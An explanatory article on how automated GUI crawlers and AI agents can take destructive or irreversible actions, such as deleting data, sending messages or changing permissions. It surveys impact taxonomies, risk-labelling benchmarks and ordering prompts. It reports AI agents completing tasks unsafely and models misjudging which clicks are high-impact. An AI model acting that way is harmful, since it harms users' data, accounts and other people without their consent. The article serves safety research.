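# Safe automated exploration of graphical applications: action ordering, login screens and destructive controls

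## What does an automated crawler do, and how can it cause harm?

A crawler is a program that explores an application by clicking buttons, opening menus and typing into fields. It records the screens it reaches and the actions that led to them. Search engine crawlers, which follow links from one web page to the next, are mostly harmless because following a link usually just fetches something to read. But a button in an application can delete a file or send an email, and often a crawler can only find out what a button does by pressing it.

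The oldest reason to run a crawler is to find bugs. Google's Robo test works through the screens of a phone app and, according to Firebase's *Run a Robo test (iOS+)*, saves logs, screenshots and a video that help developers trace the cause of a crash. According to Google's Android Developers documentation site, another of the company's tools, App Crawler, taps and swipes until it has no new actions left to perform, the app crashes or a time limit expires.

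More recent crawls collect data for AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that carry out computer tasks for someone. Training an agent takes many screens, each paired with an action, and paying people to label them is slow. For *GUIrilla*, Garkot, Shamrai and colleagues (2025) used a crawler to collect 27,171 such examples from 1,108 macOS applications. Other crawls produce a map for later use. In *SCREENSEARCH*, Solodko and Wagle (2026) describe a Microsoft system that explored 11 desktop applications for 5,524 virtual-machine hours and reduced about a million screenshots to a graph of 31,146 screens. In *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (2026), a model turns its notes from exploring an app into reusable procedures for agents and a list of the controls that may delete, send, share or purchase.

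A crawler may use the same AI model as an agent and click the same buttons, but it has no task to indicate which actions anyone wants. An agent asked to move Thursday's meeting to Friday can ignore nearly everything else on the screen, including the button that deletes the calendar. A crawler usually aims for coverage, the amount of the application it reaches, measured in screens, transitions, tasks or lines of code. *Toward Autonomous UI Exploration* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for crawlers, uses a prompt that instructs the model to map an application's full feature set and to try icons and buttons even when it does not know what they do. A crawler following that prompt could click Delete Account simply because it has not tried that button yet.

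### The crawler loop

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Automated Web GUI Testing*, describe the working cycle of web testing tools, and crawlers for phones and desktops follow much the same one. Split a little more finely, it runs like this:

1. Read the current screen.
2. List the controls on it: the buttons, menu items, text fields and anything else that a user could operate.
3. Choose one.
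4. Act on it, by clicking or typing.
5. Compare the resulting screen with the screens already on record.
6. Update the state graph, a map of the application in which the nodes are screens and the edges are the actions that lead from one to another.
7. Go on from the new screen, or return to an earlier one that still has untried controls.

The cycle repeats until time runs out or nothing is left to try. The order of the steps is a problem for safety because the crawler chooses a control at step 3 but gets its first evidence of what that control does at step 5, when the file is already gone.

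Much therefore depends on what the crawler can learn from the screen before it acts. Many crawlers read the accessibility tree, the structured list of on-screen elements that an operating system or browser provides for screen readers and other assistive software. Each entry describes one element: its role (such as button or checkbox), its label, its position and its current state, such as checked or unchecked. *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark of computer tasks for AI agents, lists the versions for Windows, macOS and Linux. Because the tree is text and includes coordinates, the crawler can work out where to click without image recognition.

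Developers have to fill in much of this information by hand, and many do it badly or not at all. For *GUIRILLA*, Garkot, Shamrai and colleagues (2026) hired five annotators to check the trees behind part of their dataset. The annotators rated 64% of screens good and 12% bad. Of the individual elements, 40% had a correct role and description, 49% had only a role, and 11% had the wrong label. When an element has only a role, a crawler can tell that it is a button, for example, but not what the button is for. These applications had trees good enough to crawl, but the researchers estimate on the project's page that only about 9% of Mac applications ship reliable accessibility data.

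The crawler can instead work from screenshots, using an image model to find the controls. It then does not depend on the developers' labels, and it can find controls that the tree leaves out. On macOS, for example, System Settings draws some of its controls in layers that have no entry in the tree, so the pipeline in *ScaleCUA* (2025) runs each screenshot through a detector and combines the results with the tree. A trash-can icon is easy to recognise in a screenshot, but neither source helps much with an unlabelled grey square.

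On websites, too, a crawler can get the controls wrong, even though it can read the page's code directly. *SpiderSapien* (Olsson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a form that pops up over a page. A person can see that the form is active and the buttons behind it are not. A crawler that reads only the code can't see this, so it clicks on something behind the form and closes the form before filling it in.

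The comparison in step 5 is hard to get right. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out in *VET* that a crawler requiring an exact match will count a new screen for every character typed in a text editor. Crawlers therefore compare simplified versions. The one in *SwipeGen* (2026) reduces each screen to a "skeleton" that de-emphasizes content likely to change, and Solodko and Wagle's system treats two screens as the same when their layout and text overlap score is at least 0.93. Liu and colleagues warn that a crawler wastes time on pages it has already explored if the comparison is too strict, and skips functions it has never tried if the comparison is too loose.

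Solodko and Wagle note that near-identical screens can hide different permissions, clipboard contents or login status. This is a safety problem because if a click changes a permission but the screen looks the same, the crawler may record that the click had no effect.

### Going deeper and going back

At the last step of the loop, the crawler can proceed depth-first or breadth-first. In depth-first traversal, it explores each new screen as soon as it opens and backs up only when it runs out of untried controls. In breadth-first traversal, it tries every control on the current screen before exploring any of the screens those controls open. On a main menu with five items, a depth-first crawler may spend an hour inside the first item before trying the second, while a breadth-first crawler opens all five before exploring their contents.

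Breadth-first exploration gives an even picture of the application early on, but the crawler must constantly return to earlier screens, which is why the website crawler in *SynWeaver* (2026) goes depth-first. The crawler in *GUITAR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for testing agents, goes breadth-first. The drawback is that it tries each element at most once and replays each path from a freshly reset server and an empty browser. The crawler in *AVP-Inspect* (2026), a paper on apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset, falls between the two. It keeps clicking while the current path still has untried buttons, then restarts the app and replays the recorded clicks that lead to another unfinished screen.

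Replaying is safe if the reset restores everything, but it may not be safe on a live account. If the path to an unexplored screen runs through a Send button, the crawler sends the message again every time it takes that path. Pressing Back has a similar limitation, since it restores the previous screen but doesn't unsend the message. Neither traversal order accounts for the consequences of an action, and given enough time both reach every control on the list.

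### Monkey testing

The simplest rule for step 3 is to choose the next action at random from those available, without judging what it will do. This is random exploration, which software testers have long called monkey testing.

An early monkey ran on the original Macintosh. Andy Hertzfeld recalls in *Monkey Lives* that in 1983 the team needed to test MacWrite and MacPaint on a machine with 128K of memory, where crashes depended on sequences of actions that were hard to reproduce. Steve Capps had already built a way to play back recorded mouse and keyboard events for a guided tour. He used it to feed the current application random events, with set percentages of menu commands, window drags and other actions. The monkey kept no state graph and no list of what it had tried.

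The team thought a good application should be able to withstand the Monkey all night. Runs seldom lasted more than 20 minutes, even when nothing crashed, because the Monkey eventually selected Quit. Bill Atkinson's solution was a system flag called "MonkeyLives", which indicated that the Monkey was running so that applications could disable Quit and any other areas it should avoid. This allowed the Monkey to run all night.

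Android's tool of the same name works similarly. It sends a device a pseudo-random stream of clicks, touches and gestures. A developer who supplies the same seed number gets the same stream again, which helps reproduce a crash. According to Android Developers, the Monkey sends events to every application installed on the device if no options are set. Developers can restrict it to chosen applications, and it then blocks attempts to leave them.

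Android also has a version of Atkinson's flag. A test can declare itself a monkey, and applications may then decline to carry out certain actions. Google's *Allow for declaring a test as a monkey type test*, a change to the Android source code, explains that a random test could otherwise do harm or annoy people, for instance by calling 911 or posting messages on a public forum. The Android Developers reference page still gives the same two examples. The protection is voluntary and works only if an application's developers have built in a check for the flag. That suits a company testing its own software, but someone who crawls a thousand applications written by strangers has no reason to assume that any of them checks it.

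### Some random clicks in a notes application

In a hypothetical example, a crawler picks controls at random in a notes application. The main screen has a list of notes, a New Note button, a Trash folder and a gear icon for settings. Each open note has a Share button and a trash-can icon above the text. The Trash folder has an Empty Trash button. The settings include a "Public links" switch, an Upgrade button and an Account screen with a Sign Out control. The account belongs to a real person, who keeps forty notes in it and shares a few of them with two colleagues.

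The crawler opens a note called "Flat lease" and clicks the trash can. The note disappears from the list and moves to the Trash folder, where a person could still recover it. A few clicks later, the crawler opens that folder and presses Empty Trash. A confirmation dialog appears with two buttons. If the crawler chooses between them at random, it has a 50% chance of pressing Delete, which would permanently erase the note.

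This is **lost data**, and the control that caused it is a destructive control, meaning one whose use removes or overwrites something the crawler cannot restore. By that definition Empty Trash is destructive but the trash-can icon is not, although it looks just as alarming. Controls that carry no warning can also be destructive. Suppose the crawler selects the text of another note and types a filler word over it (Garkot and colleagues' crawler uses "DEFAULT" by default when it runs without a language model). If the application saves automatically and keeps no old versions, that note's text is lost as permanently as the lease.

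Next the crawler opens a draft complaint about one of the two colleagues and clicks Share. The application suggests both of them as recipients. Two more clicks, on a name and then on Send, put the draft in that person's inbox. **Effects on other people** are harder to put right than most lost data, because a backup can restore a deleted note but can't recall an email. Android's two examples, the emergency call and the forum post, are both effects of this kind.

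The crawler selects the gear icon and flips the "Public links" switch, which makes every note readable to anyone who has its address. The only visible change is a small circle sliding from left to right. An action's impact is its consequence for data, accounts, money or other people, and it can be completely unrelated to how much the screen changes. Opening a harmless help page, for example, redraws the whole window. **Changed accounts or permissions** are therefore easy to miss, and they can outlast the crawl by months. The Upgrade button is in the same group, as pressing it may start a subscription if a payment card is on file.

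Then the crawler selects Sign Out and confirms it. The application returns to its welcome screen, and because the crawler has no password, it spends the rest of its hour clicking around a login form. A **crawl cut short by a logout** does little harm to the owner of the notes, and the crawler can hardly do more damage from outside the account. But the person who wanted the map or the bug reports gets very little from the hour.

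Wang and colleagues logged in to Microsoft OneNote and ran Ape, an Android testing tool, on it for an hour. After about two minutes, Ape signed itself out. It had reached 7 of the app's 76 activities (Android's term for an app's main screens) by then, and it reached only two more in the remaining 58 minutes. Ape keeps a model of the app and works through untried actions rather than clicking at random. When the sign-out dialog first appeared, Ape clicked Cancel and returned to the account screen. It then pressed Sign Out again because the dialog still had one button it had not tried.

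## How can a crawler tell which actions are high-impact?

Ape pressed Sign Out a second time because it had no way to tell that button from any other. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), a paper on how AI agents fail, calls this "irreversibility blindness", meaning that the agent treats "Confirm Delete" exactly as it treats "Next". To avoid this, a crawler has to estimate an action's impact before it clicks, using only what is on the screen and any information the software provides about its controls.

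### How much the screen changes

Changes to the screen are the easiest thing for a crawler to measure. Garkot and colleagues call a change significant when an interaction adds or removes more than 10 interface elements. They use this threshold to organise their state graph, where each node lists the actions whose changes stay below the threshold. This is a sensible way to organise the graph, but it would be close to useless as a measure of harm.

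In the notes application, pressing Send irreversibly emails the draft complaint to a colleague, but on screen it only closes a small sharing panel with perhaps six elements. Opening the settings replaces a list of forty notes with a page of switches, which adds and removes dozens of elements without changing anyone's data. The 10-element rule therefore classes Send as insignificant and "Open settings" as significant, so a crawler that used it to avoid harmful actions would avoid the settings and send the email.

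The crawler also can't get the count until after it clicks. It could learn to predict the count from similar buttons it has already pressed, but even an accurate prediction would be of the wrong quantity.

The two measures are easy to confuse. In Garkot and colleagues' description of their crawler's order, controls that barely alter the screen come first and controls with serious consequences, such as Delete, come later, as if these were two ends of the same scale.

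Checking the new screen against an expected one has the same weakness. *PrecogUI* (2026) describes an agent that checks for visual anomalies and unexpected transitions between screens. The paper explicitly states that this check does not authorise transactions or other irreversible actions. A successful payment leads to the expected screen, so there is no anomaly to detect.

### A taxonomy of consequences

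In *From Interaction to Impact* (2024), Zhang, Schoop and colleagues at the University of Washington and Apple drafted a list of the ways an action on a phone can matter. Twelve experts in language models, AI safety and interface understanding then revised the list over four one-hour workshops. The final version, presented at the IUI conference in 2025, has 10 general categories divided into 35 specific ones. The examples below come from the paper.

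| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User intent | What the person wants to achieve | Buying an item, changing a privacy setting |
| Impact on the interface | What changes on the screen | Switching to dark mode |
| Impact on the user | Changes to knowledge, assets, habits or privacy | A purchase that reduces a balance |
| Impact on other users | What others receive, reveal or think | Sharing a contact's details without consent |
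| Reversibility | How hard the action is to undo | Retracting a message within two minutes |
| Rollback effects | What remains after undoing it | Confirmation emails after a cancelled order |
| Idempotency | What happens on repetition | Pressing Save again without creating a duplicate |
| Statefulness | Whether the effect depends on circumstances | A bank login from abroad that triggers extra checks |
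| Execution verification | Whether the screen shows that it worked | Turning off a garden's watering system by phone |
| Impact scope | When the effect appears | A screenshot of a password, which is a risk later on |

One of the ten rows here covers changes to the interface, separate from the rows for the user and for other people. The first draft had no row for other people, and the researchers added it after the workshops.

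The experts also made the reversibility categories more detailed. The draft classified actions as instantly reversible, reversible in several steps, or irreversible without outside help. The final version adds actions that a person can undo only before a deadline, and actions that get harder to undo as a process advances, such as an order that is simple to cancel until it ships.

People sometimes miss the effects of their own actions. One expert accidentally changed the difficulty level in a language-learning app. She did not notice right away, and the change affected her learning for a long time.

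Zhang and colleagues wanted to test whether language models could apply the taxonomy, but existing datasets had few examples of actions with consequences. Their annotators rated samples from two of these datasets, AndroidControl and MoTIF, and found at least a moderate impact in only 7.8% and 1.9% of cases, respectively. The researchers therefore gave 15 participants test accounts for a selection of 97 popular apps and asked them to record actions that people would not want an AI agent to perform alone. Of the 250 resulting recordings, 209 were complete enough to label.

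The annotators rated a recording's impact as "minimal" if they would let the action run automatically (26.8% of recordings), "moderate" if they would want to confirm it first (49.3%), and "significant" if they would insist on doing it themselves (23.9%).

The researchers then tested how well five models could predict these levels. The best score was 58.4%, from a version of GPT-4 that could see the screenshots and had the taxonomy, worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. Without any of that help, it scored 25.8%. Answering "moderate" every time would have scored 49.3%, about nine points below the best result. Simply adding the taxonomy to the prompt lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 56.0% to 43.1%.

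The models often overestimated the impact of actions. GPT-4, for example, rated clearing a calculator's history as significant even though the history was empty. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models react to anything that sounds like deletion, whatever the context.

Reversibility was hard for both the models and the human annotators to judge. The models identified the right grade between 47% and 67% of the time. The annotators, who could see the complete recording, agreed with each other on the overall impact level in 95.0% of cases but on reversibility in only 55.5%. With five grades to choose from, this is well above chance, but it still makes the labels an unreliable standard for testing whether a model can judge reversibility, which a crawler badly needs to do.

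### Labels for single clicks

Zhang and colleagues' recordings show whole sequences, 5.3 screens long on average, but a crawler has to decide one click at a time. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) provides data for that decision. It covers 4,939 actions on 193 websites and gives each action one of three labels.

- **SAFE** actions have only trivial effects that change nothing lasting, such as following a link, using the search bar or typing a review without submitting it.
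- **LOW** actions have minor, reversible consequences for the user alone. Logging out, changing the language and adding an item to a cart belong here.
- **HIGH** actions have significant or irreversible consequences, may affect other people, or carry legal, financial or ethical risks. Examples are posting a public review, sending an email, scheduling a test drive and deleting an account.

The labels describe risk to the user, which is not quite the same as risk to the crawl. Logging out is labeled LOW, although a logout ruined Ape's one-hour run on OneNote.

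Trained annotators spent up to an hour on each website looking for every action that changed something. The researchers told them to carry out an action only when they could not otherwise tell how risky it was, and let them correct the label after seeing the result. The models had to predict the label without carrying out the action, although even professional annotators sometimes had to try an action to judge its risk.

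Accuracy is the share of all actions that a model labels correctly. Recall on HIGH actions is the share of truly HIGH actions that it labels HIGH. A crawler would perform the HIGH actions that the model misses. Zheng and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning were more accurate than models that answered directly, but tended to underrate HIGH actions. o3 caught between 26% and 51% of them, depending on the test set and on whether it worked from screenshots or text.

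The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, by training it further on 1,982 of the labelled actions. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 80% and its recall on HIGH actions from 20% to 76%. The gains varied with how unfamiliar the test websites were:

| Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | HIGH recall before | HIGH recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New actions on websites from the training data | 39.0% | 86.7% | 20.2% | 83.2% |
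| New websites on familiar subjects | 42.8% | 87.8% | 21.1% | 90.2% |
| Little-visited websites | 26.6% | 84.6% | 14.0% | 86.0% |
| New subject areas (social media and entertainment) | 38.3% | 75.2% | 22.3% | 66.8% |

The last row is probably the best guide for a crawler, since crawlers explore applications that nobody has labelled. In that row, the fine-tuned model still missed a third of the HIGH actions, on the kind of website where many of them affect other people. Desktop software differs even more from the training data, and Zheng and colleagues did not test it.

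A newer benchmark, *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), does cover the desktop. It gives models a screenshot, an accessibility tree, a user's instruction and a proposed action, and asks whether the action is allowed, unrelated to the instruction or unsafe. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labelled 79.9% of 324 actions correctly. Of the actions it labelled unsafe, 84% were unsafe, and its combined score implies that it caught about 69% of all the unsafe actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 48%.

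These figures are not directly comparable with WebGuard's, because *OSGuard* labels actions in relation to a task, and a crawler has none. An action can be labelled unsafe simply because it goes further than the user asked. But Gemini scored roughly as well as WebGuard's fine-tuned model without any special training, so general-purpose models seem to be catching up. Labs have since released stronger models, which may well do better.

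*OSGuard* also includes a harder test. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan altered 45 desktop tasks so that an obvious way of completing each one would damage something else, such as a file the user wanted to keep. An agent working alone completed 17 of the tasks unsafely (37.8%). With Gemini checking every action before it ran, the agent completed 15 unsafely (33.3%).

### Misses and false alarms

Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, even though some of a crawler's mistakes are much more harmful than others. A crawler that wrongly flags a harmless control misses a screen or interrupts a person for a few seconds, but one that wrongly clears a HIGH control may delete an account.

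A little arithmetic shows how lopsided the decision is. Let *p* be the probability that a control is harmful, *H* the cost of pressing it if it is, and *S* the cost of skipping it if it is not. Pressing has an expected cost of *p* × *H*, and skipping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *S*. The crawler should therefore skip the control whenever

*p* > *S* / (*S* + *H*).

If deleting an account is 99 times as bad as missing a screen, the crawler should avoid any control with more than a 1% chance of deleting an account. A crawler that relies only on the most likely label would press a control with a 40% chance of deleting an account.

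Small error rates also add up over a crawl. Zheng and colleagues point out that a detector with 95% recall still misses one risky action in 20, which they consider intolerable where money or legal commitments are involved. A crawler that works through every control will encounter all the risky actions, while an agent with a single task might encounter one or none.

If an application has ten HIGH controls and the model's errors are independent, the chance that the model misses at least one is 1 − *r*¹⁰, where *r* is its recall. That chance is about 94% at WebGuard's 76% recall, 40% at 95% recall, and nearly 10% at 99% recall. Real errors are not independent, since a model that misreads one Share button will probably misread the next, but a model with high recall can still have a substantial chance of missing at least one control.

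A model that labels every control HIGH has perfect recall but leaves the crawler with nothing to explore. In one configuration, GPT-4o-mini came close to doing this. It caught between 64% and 80% of HIGH actions, more than most larger models, but recognised only 7% to 22% of the LOW ones.

False alarms are especially harmful when the flagged control leads to further screens. Zheng and colleagues found that models labelled a Checkout button HIGH, although clicking it does not necessarily place an order. Models also flagged intermediate steps in a US passport application, although the user only commits at the final Submit. A crawler that avoided these controls would never reach the payment page or most of the passport form.

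### What the software declares

A crawler would not have to guess what each action does if the software labeled its actions in advance. The web has had something like this for decades. Every request a browser sends to a website names a method, such as GET to retrieve a page, POST to submit something for processing, or DELETE to remove something.

These requests use HTTP, whose current standard is RFC 9110 (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022). It defines a method as safe if it is essentially read-only, meaning that the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014) lists GET as safe and DELETE as not safe. According to the standard, the distinction is meant to let automatic programs such as search engine crawlers fetch pages without causing harm.

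The registry also records whether each method is idempotent, meaning that sending the same request twice has the same intended effect as sending it once. DELETE is not safe, but it is idempotent, because a file that is already gone can't be deleted again. POST is not guaranteed to be idempotent, so a crawler that replays its path could send the same email twice.

But the declaration covers only what the client asks for. Nothing in HTTP stops a website from deleting a record when it receives a GET request. RFC 9110 says that if an address such as "page?do=delete" performs an unsafe action, the site owner must disable that action for safe methods such as GET.

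In May 2005, Google launched a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing by fetching linked pages before the user clicked on them. Two days later, *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on Signal v. Noise, the blog of the software company 37signals, warned developers that the program was in effect clicking every link on a page, including "delete this". Users of Backpack, a 37signals product, had reported that their pages were disappearing. The accelerator ran on the user's own computer, so passwords did not keep it out, and it ignored the "Are you sure?" dialogs meant to protect the delete links.

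One reader commented that the accelerator had deleted important sales leads from a company database. Another could not use webmail because the program kept following the sign-out link, much as Ape did years later. The extent of the damage is unclear. Several readers tested the accelerator and could not get it to fetch ordinary links, or found that it did so only when they held the pointer over one. Hicks (2005), in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, reported complaints about broken web applications and users receiving pages under other people's logins.

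Much of the discussion under the post was about who was to blame. Some readers argued that a website which deletes things on a GET request is broken. David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals replied that the standard said "SHOULD NOT", which left room for exceptions, and that crawlers had never been able to reach pages behind a login. I think most developers would now agree that the first group had the better reading of the standard, but that didn't restore users' deleted pages.

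A crawler also learns little from the method about the many requests that fall in between. Websites often send long search queries by POST, the same method they use for order forms, so a cautious crawler would have to avoid both. IETF's draft *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025) proposes a new method for this case, a safe request that can carry content. It has since become a standard, RFC 10008, according to http.dev's *HTTP Methods*, but it will help crawlers only on websites that adopt it.

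Desktop applications offer a crawler nothing comparable. Buttons that empty the trash and open a help page have the same role in the accessibility tree. The closest parallel is the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to tools they call directly, without a graphical interface. It lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, compared these hints with their own registry of how reversible each tool is. The two differed for 118 of 481 tools, with the hint stricter in 85 cases and more lenient in 33. Ten tools that the registry lists as irreversible had a read-only hint. The differences are not necessarily all developers' mistakes, because Waghmare and Sufi drafted the registry with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed 148 of its ratings, again with AI suggestions, only 75 stayed the same.

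### What a label leaves out

In the notes application, clicking "Delete" above an empty draft removes nothing of value, but clicking "Delete" on the Account screen may remove the account and all forty notes. A crawler can often tell these apart by reading the heading and the surrounding text. But the screen doesn't show other relevant facts, such as whether the application keeps deleted notes for 30 days or whether anyone has a backup.

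An action's impact depends as much on the data it affects as on the control. In one *OSGuard* task, the instruction is to clear the user's YouTube history. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan added other websites to the browsing history, so the same button for clearing everything, which would have been fine to use before, now deleted records the user had not asked to lose. GPT-4 made the reverse mistake with the empty calculator when it recognised the dangerous word but overlooked that there was nothing to delete.

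Whether an action is reversible therefore depends on the situation as well as the control. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is compensable if a further action can reach an acceptable equivalent at a known cost. It is restorable only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the program already has permission to write it back, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. An email to someone outside fails the last condition as soon as it is delivered, even if the sender can delete it afterwards.

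Their experiments show that the risk of an action such as "Close tab" can depend heavily on details its label doesn't mention. They typed text into a web page, closed the tab without saving and reopened it. In Chromium and Firefox, the text came back if it had been in a plain text box. In Safari it did not, and text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers. The test setups differed between browsers, so this is not a fair ranking of them.

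Undoing an action can also cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi changed a file, let a second writer edit it, and then restored the original version. This erased the second writer's work in all eight trials. A crawler that undoes its changes to a shared document could erase a colleague's edits in the same way.

*POLAR* (2026), a system for agents that call tools, turns such conditions into a score between 0 and 1. An action with a true inverse scores *w*, a weight set in its annotation. If a second action only compensates for the first, the score is *w* × (1 − *l*), where *l* represents what is lost. If the undo has a limit, such as a deadline, the score is *w* while the limit holds and 0 afterwards. Actions with external side effects score 0. A message that its sender can retract for two minutes would therefore become irreversible after that time, even if the crawler was exploring another screen.

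The calculation is simple once someone has written down which action undoes which, and under what conditions. A crawler exploring the 1,108 macOS applications in Garkot and colleagues' dataset would have to infer this from each element's label, and about half of the elements their annotators checked had a role but no label.

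## How does a crawler order actions from low to high impact?

A crawler that uses impact ordering ranks the controls on a screen by their likely impact and tries the least consequential first. Labels may be good enough for this ranking even when they are too unreliable to show whether a control is safe. For example, a crawler that cannot estimate how much damage "Empty Trash" could do can still rank it as riskier than "Help" and press "Help" first. If the ranking is good, the crawler will have collected most of its screens before anything goes wrong, and it may run out of time before it reaches the most harmful controls.

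GUIrilla, a macOS crawler by Garkot and colleagues, orders actions from low to high impact using a short prompt, which they published.

### From accessibility tree to ordered list

GUIrilla installs an application, explores it for up to two hours by default, and then uninstalls it. The researchers started with 12,298 Mac applications, of which 1,108 installed, supported the accessibility framework and produced a state graph. On each screen, the crawler reads the accessibility tree and uses fixed rules called handlers to deal with common problems. One handler manages pop-ups, another drops elements that are in the tree but not on the screen, a third expands menus, and a fourth handles entries with missing information.

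The crawler also sends GPT-4 the list of elements, each with an ID number. Garkot and colleagues call this use of the model the Order and Login Agent. The crawler prompts the model to give a "logical interaction order" and to consider irreversible actions and screen transitions. The model replies in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily, with up to eight groups of element IDs in the order the crawler should try them, and two yes-or-no flags. One flag marks a login page, where the crawler asks for a person's help, and the other marks a screen that requires system access.

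The crawler then works through the list, clicking or typing. For text fields, a second GPT-4 prompt supplies plausible input, such as "Yellow Submarine" for a music app's search box. When an action opens a new screen, the crawler needs a new list for that screen.

Two kinds of group help the crawler avoid redundant clicks. Groups whose names start with "dynamic" hold the entries of a changing list, such as emails or notes, and those whose names start with "repeated" hold options of which the crawler needs to try only one, such as dates or categories. One of the prompt's two examples has 33 elements: three menu buttons, four emails, 24 time options, and two buttons in a popover (a small panel that opens on top of the window). Trying one time option instead of all 24 cuts the clicks from 33 to 10. Opening one email instead of four would cut them to 7, although the prompt doesn't specify how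 many entries of a dynamic list the crawler should try.

Clicking only a few controls from a group of similar ones reduces the chances of doing harm, but this is safe only if the controls are interchangeable. The entries in a list of 24 times of day probably are. The options "keep deleted notes for 30 days", "for 7 days" and "don't keep them" look like the same kind of group, but picking the wrong one changes what happens to every note the owner deletes from then on.

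### What the prompt leaves out

According to the paper, the agent orders actions from minimal interface changes to controls such as Delete. On the project's page, Garkot and colleagues make the stronger claim that the agent queues irreversible or dangerous actions last.

The prompt contains neither rule. It has no scale of impact, no list of dangerous controls and no instruction to put irreversible actions last, only one to "consider" them. GPT-4 would probably infer the intended order, since an order that begins with Delete is hard to call logical. But this is a guess, because the researchers do not report how often it put destructive controls last.

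The prompt gives explicit priority only to elements in popovers, content switches and window controls. Trying popovers first makes sense because a popover often closes when the user clicks outside it. The other two priorities are odder. A content switch, such as a tab, can replace most of the screen, so trying it early conflicts with starting with minimal changes. On a Mac, "window controls" would normally mean the three coloured buttons that close, minimise and enlarge a window, and closing the window early would interrupt its exploration.

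The prompt's example doesn't follow the priority either. It puts the popover buttons last, after the menus, the emails and the times, which contradicts the instruction. The model gets no guidance on Delete, because neither of the prompt's two examples includes a destructive control.

This matters most when an application asks for confirmation. If the question "Delete this note permanently?" opens in a popover with Delete and Cancel buttons, the instruction to prioritise popovers covers both buttons. The model can still put Cancel ahead of Delete, but that depends on its own judgement.

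Finally, the prompt requires the model to include every element ID it receives. This is a sensible precaution, because omitted elements would leave gaps in the state graph, but it also means the model can only postpone a control, not exclude it.

### The notes application in order

In the notes application from the earlier example, suppose the window is wide enough to show an open note beside the list. The crawler might number the controls like this:

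| ID | Control |
|---|---|
| 1 | New Note |
| 2 | Trash folder |
| 3 | Settings (gear icon) |
| 4–43 | The forty notes in the list |
| 44 | Share |
| 45 | Trash can for the open note |
| 46 | Text of the open note |

The following reply is an illustration, not output from GUIrilla. It leaves out the window's own buttons and, like the prompt's example, shortens the long group with dots.

```
{
  "action_order": [
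    {"navigation": [3, 2]},
    {"dynamic_notes": [4, ..., 43]},
    {"create_note": [1]},
    {"note_text": [46]},
    {"sharing": [44]},
    {"delete": [45]}
  ],
  "login_page": false,
  "system_access_required": false
}
```

The crawler's order of actions seems careful. It browsed the application first, then created something, and left the trash can until the end, whereas the random crawler used the trash can almost immediately.

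The last two groups are in the wrong order by impact, though, because the owner can recover a deleted note from the Trash folder but can't retrieve a shared one from a colleague's inbox. A model could easily make this mistake because "delete" sounds more drastic than "share", and GPT-4 had already overestimated the impact of deletion with the empty calculator.

The text field is also in the wrong place in the order. The model treats it as an ordinary field, and filling in fields is part of a crawler's job, but typing over the note can destroy it permanently, as in the random crawl. Realistic input is arguably worse here than the filler word "DEFAULT", because the owner may not notice for months that something like a shopping list has replaced the text about the flat's deposit.

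A larger problem is that the order covers only one screen. The first item in the reply is the gear icon, which is harmless in itself but opens the settings. There the crawler requests a new list and finds the "Public links" switch, the Upgrade button and the Account screen. A depth-first crawler works through all of these before it returns to the notes. If it opens the Account screen, where the only controls are Back and Sign Out, it can sign itself out and end the crawl before opening a single note, even if Sign Out is last in that screen's list.

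"Last" therefore means last on the current screen, which can be very early in the crawl. GUIrilla's state graphs have an average depth of 3.5, so a typical crawl goes through several separately ordered lists. The diagram on the project's page includes a "graph ordering" component next to the one for element ordering, which may partly correct this problem. Neither the page nor the paper explains how it works, and the prompt covers only the elements of one screen.

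A crawler could avoid the problem by keeping a single list for the whole application. After the first screen, the list would contain the 46 controls above. After visiting the settings, the crawler would merge the new controls into the same list, and Sign Out would come after all forty notes. The crawler would then have to move back and forth between screens a lot, because the next control on the list is often on another screen, and each return trip is risky if the path runs through a button like Send.

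### When the labels are missing or wrong

Every control in the example had a correct label, but in Garkot and colleagues' audit only 40% of elements did. The annotators checked the dataset's test applications, which have larger and more complicated trees than the rest, so the share across the whole dataset may be somewhat higher.

At the audit's rates, a toolbar with ten buttons has about five with no name and one with a wrong name. If the trash can has no name, GPT-4 receives only the button's position, next to one called Share. It might infer from Share that the button also does something to a note. If four nameless buttons are in a row, any order GPT-4 gives them is arbitrary.

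A wrong label can do more damage than a missing one. Suppose a developer copied the code for a "Show info" button to make the trash can button and forgot to change the label. GPT-4 would put the trash can near the front of the list, which would be reasonable given the information it had, and its reply would not indicate that anything was wrong.

An element's ranking sometimes depends on a single field. The project's page shows a sample entry from a real application's tree. The element has no name, so the crawler fills in "empty-name-AXImage", and its role is "image". Only the description, "UpgradeToProHomeBanner", shows that it is an advertisement for a paid version. If the developer had left the description blank, the banner would have looked like a decorative picture. The prompt tells GPT-4 to work out an element's type from its description if necessary, so the model has a fair chance of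 placing the banner among the riskier controls.

Even if a crawler orders its actions perfectly, it can hit the wrong control by clicking at the centre of an inaccurate outline. The annotators found that the tree gave an accurate outline for 80% of elements, and that 10% had outlines extending beyond the visible window. In the notes application, Share and the trash can are next to each other, so an error of one button's width is enough to make the crawler click one instead of the other.

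*ScaleCUA* reports that in some Ubuntu Linux applications, the accessibility tree gives wrong, shifted coordinates for every element just after launch. A short series of random interactions inside the window corrected them. This fix is reasonable on a disposable test machine, but on a real account it means the crawler takes its first few actions before it can order them by impact.

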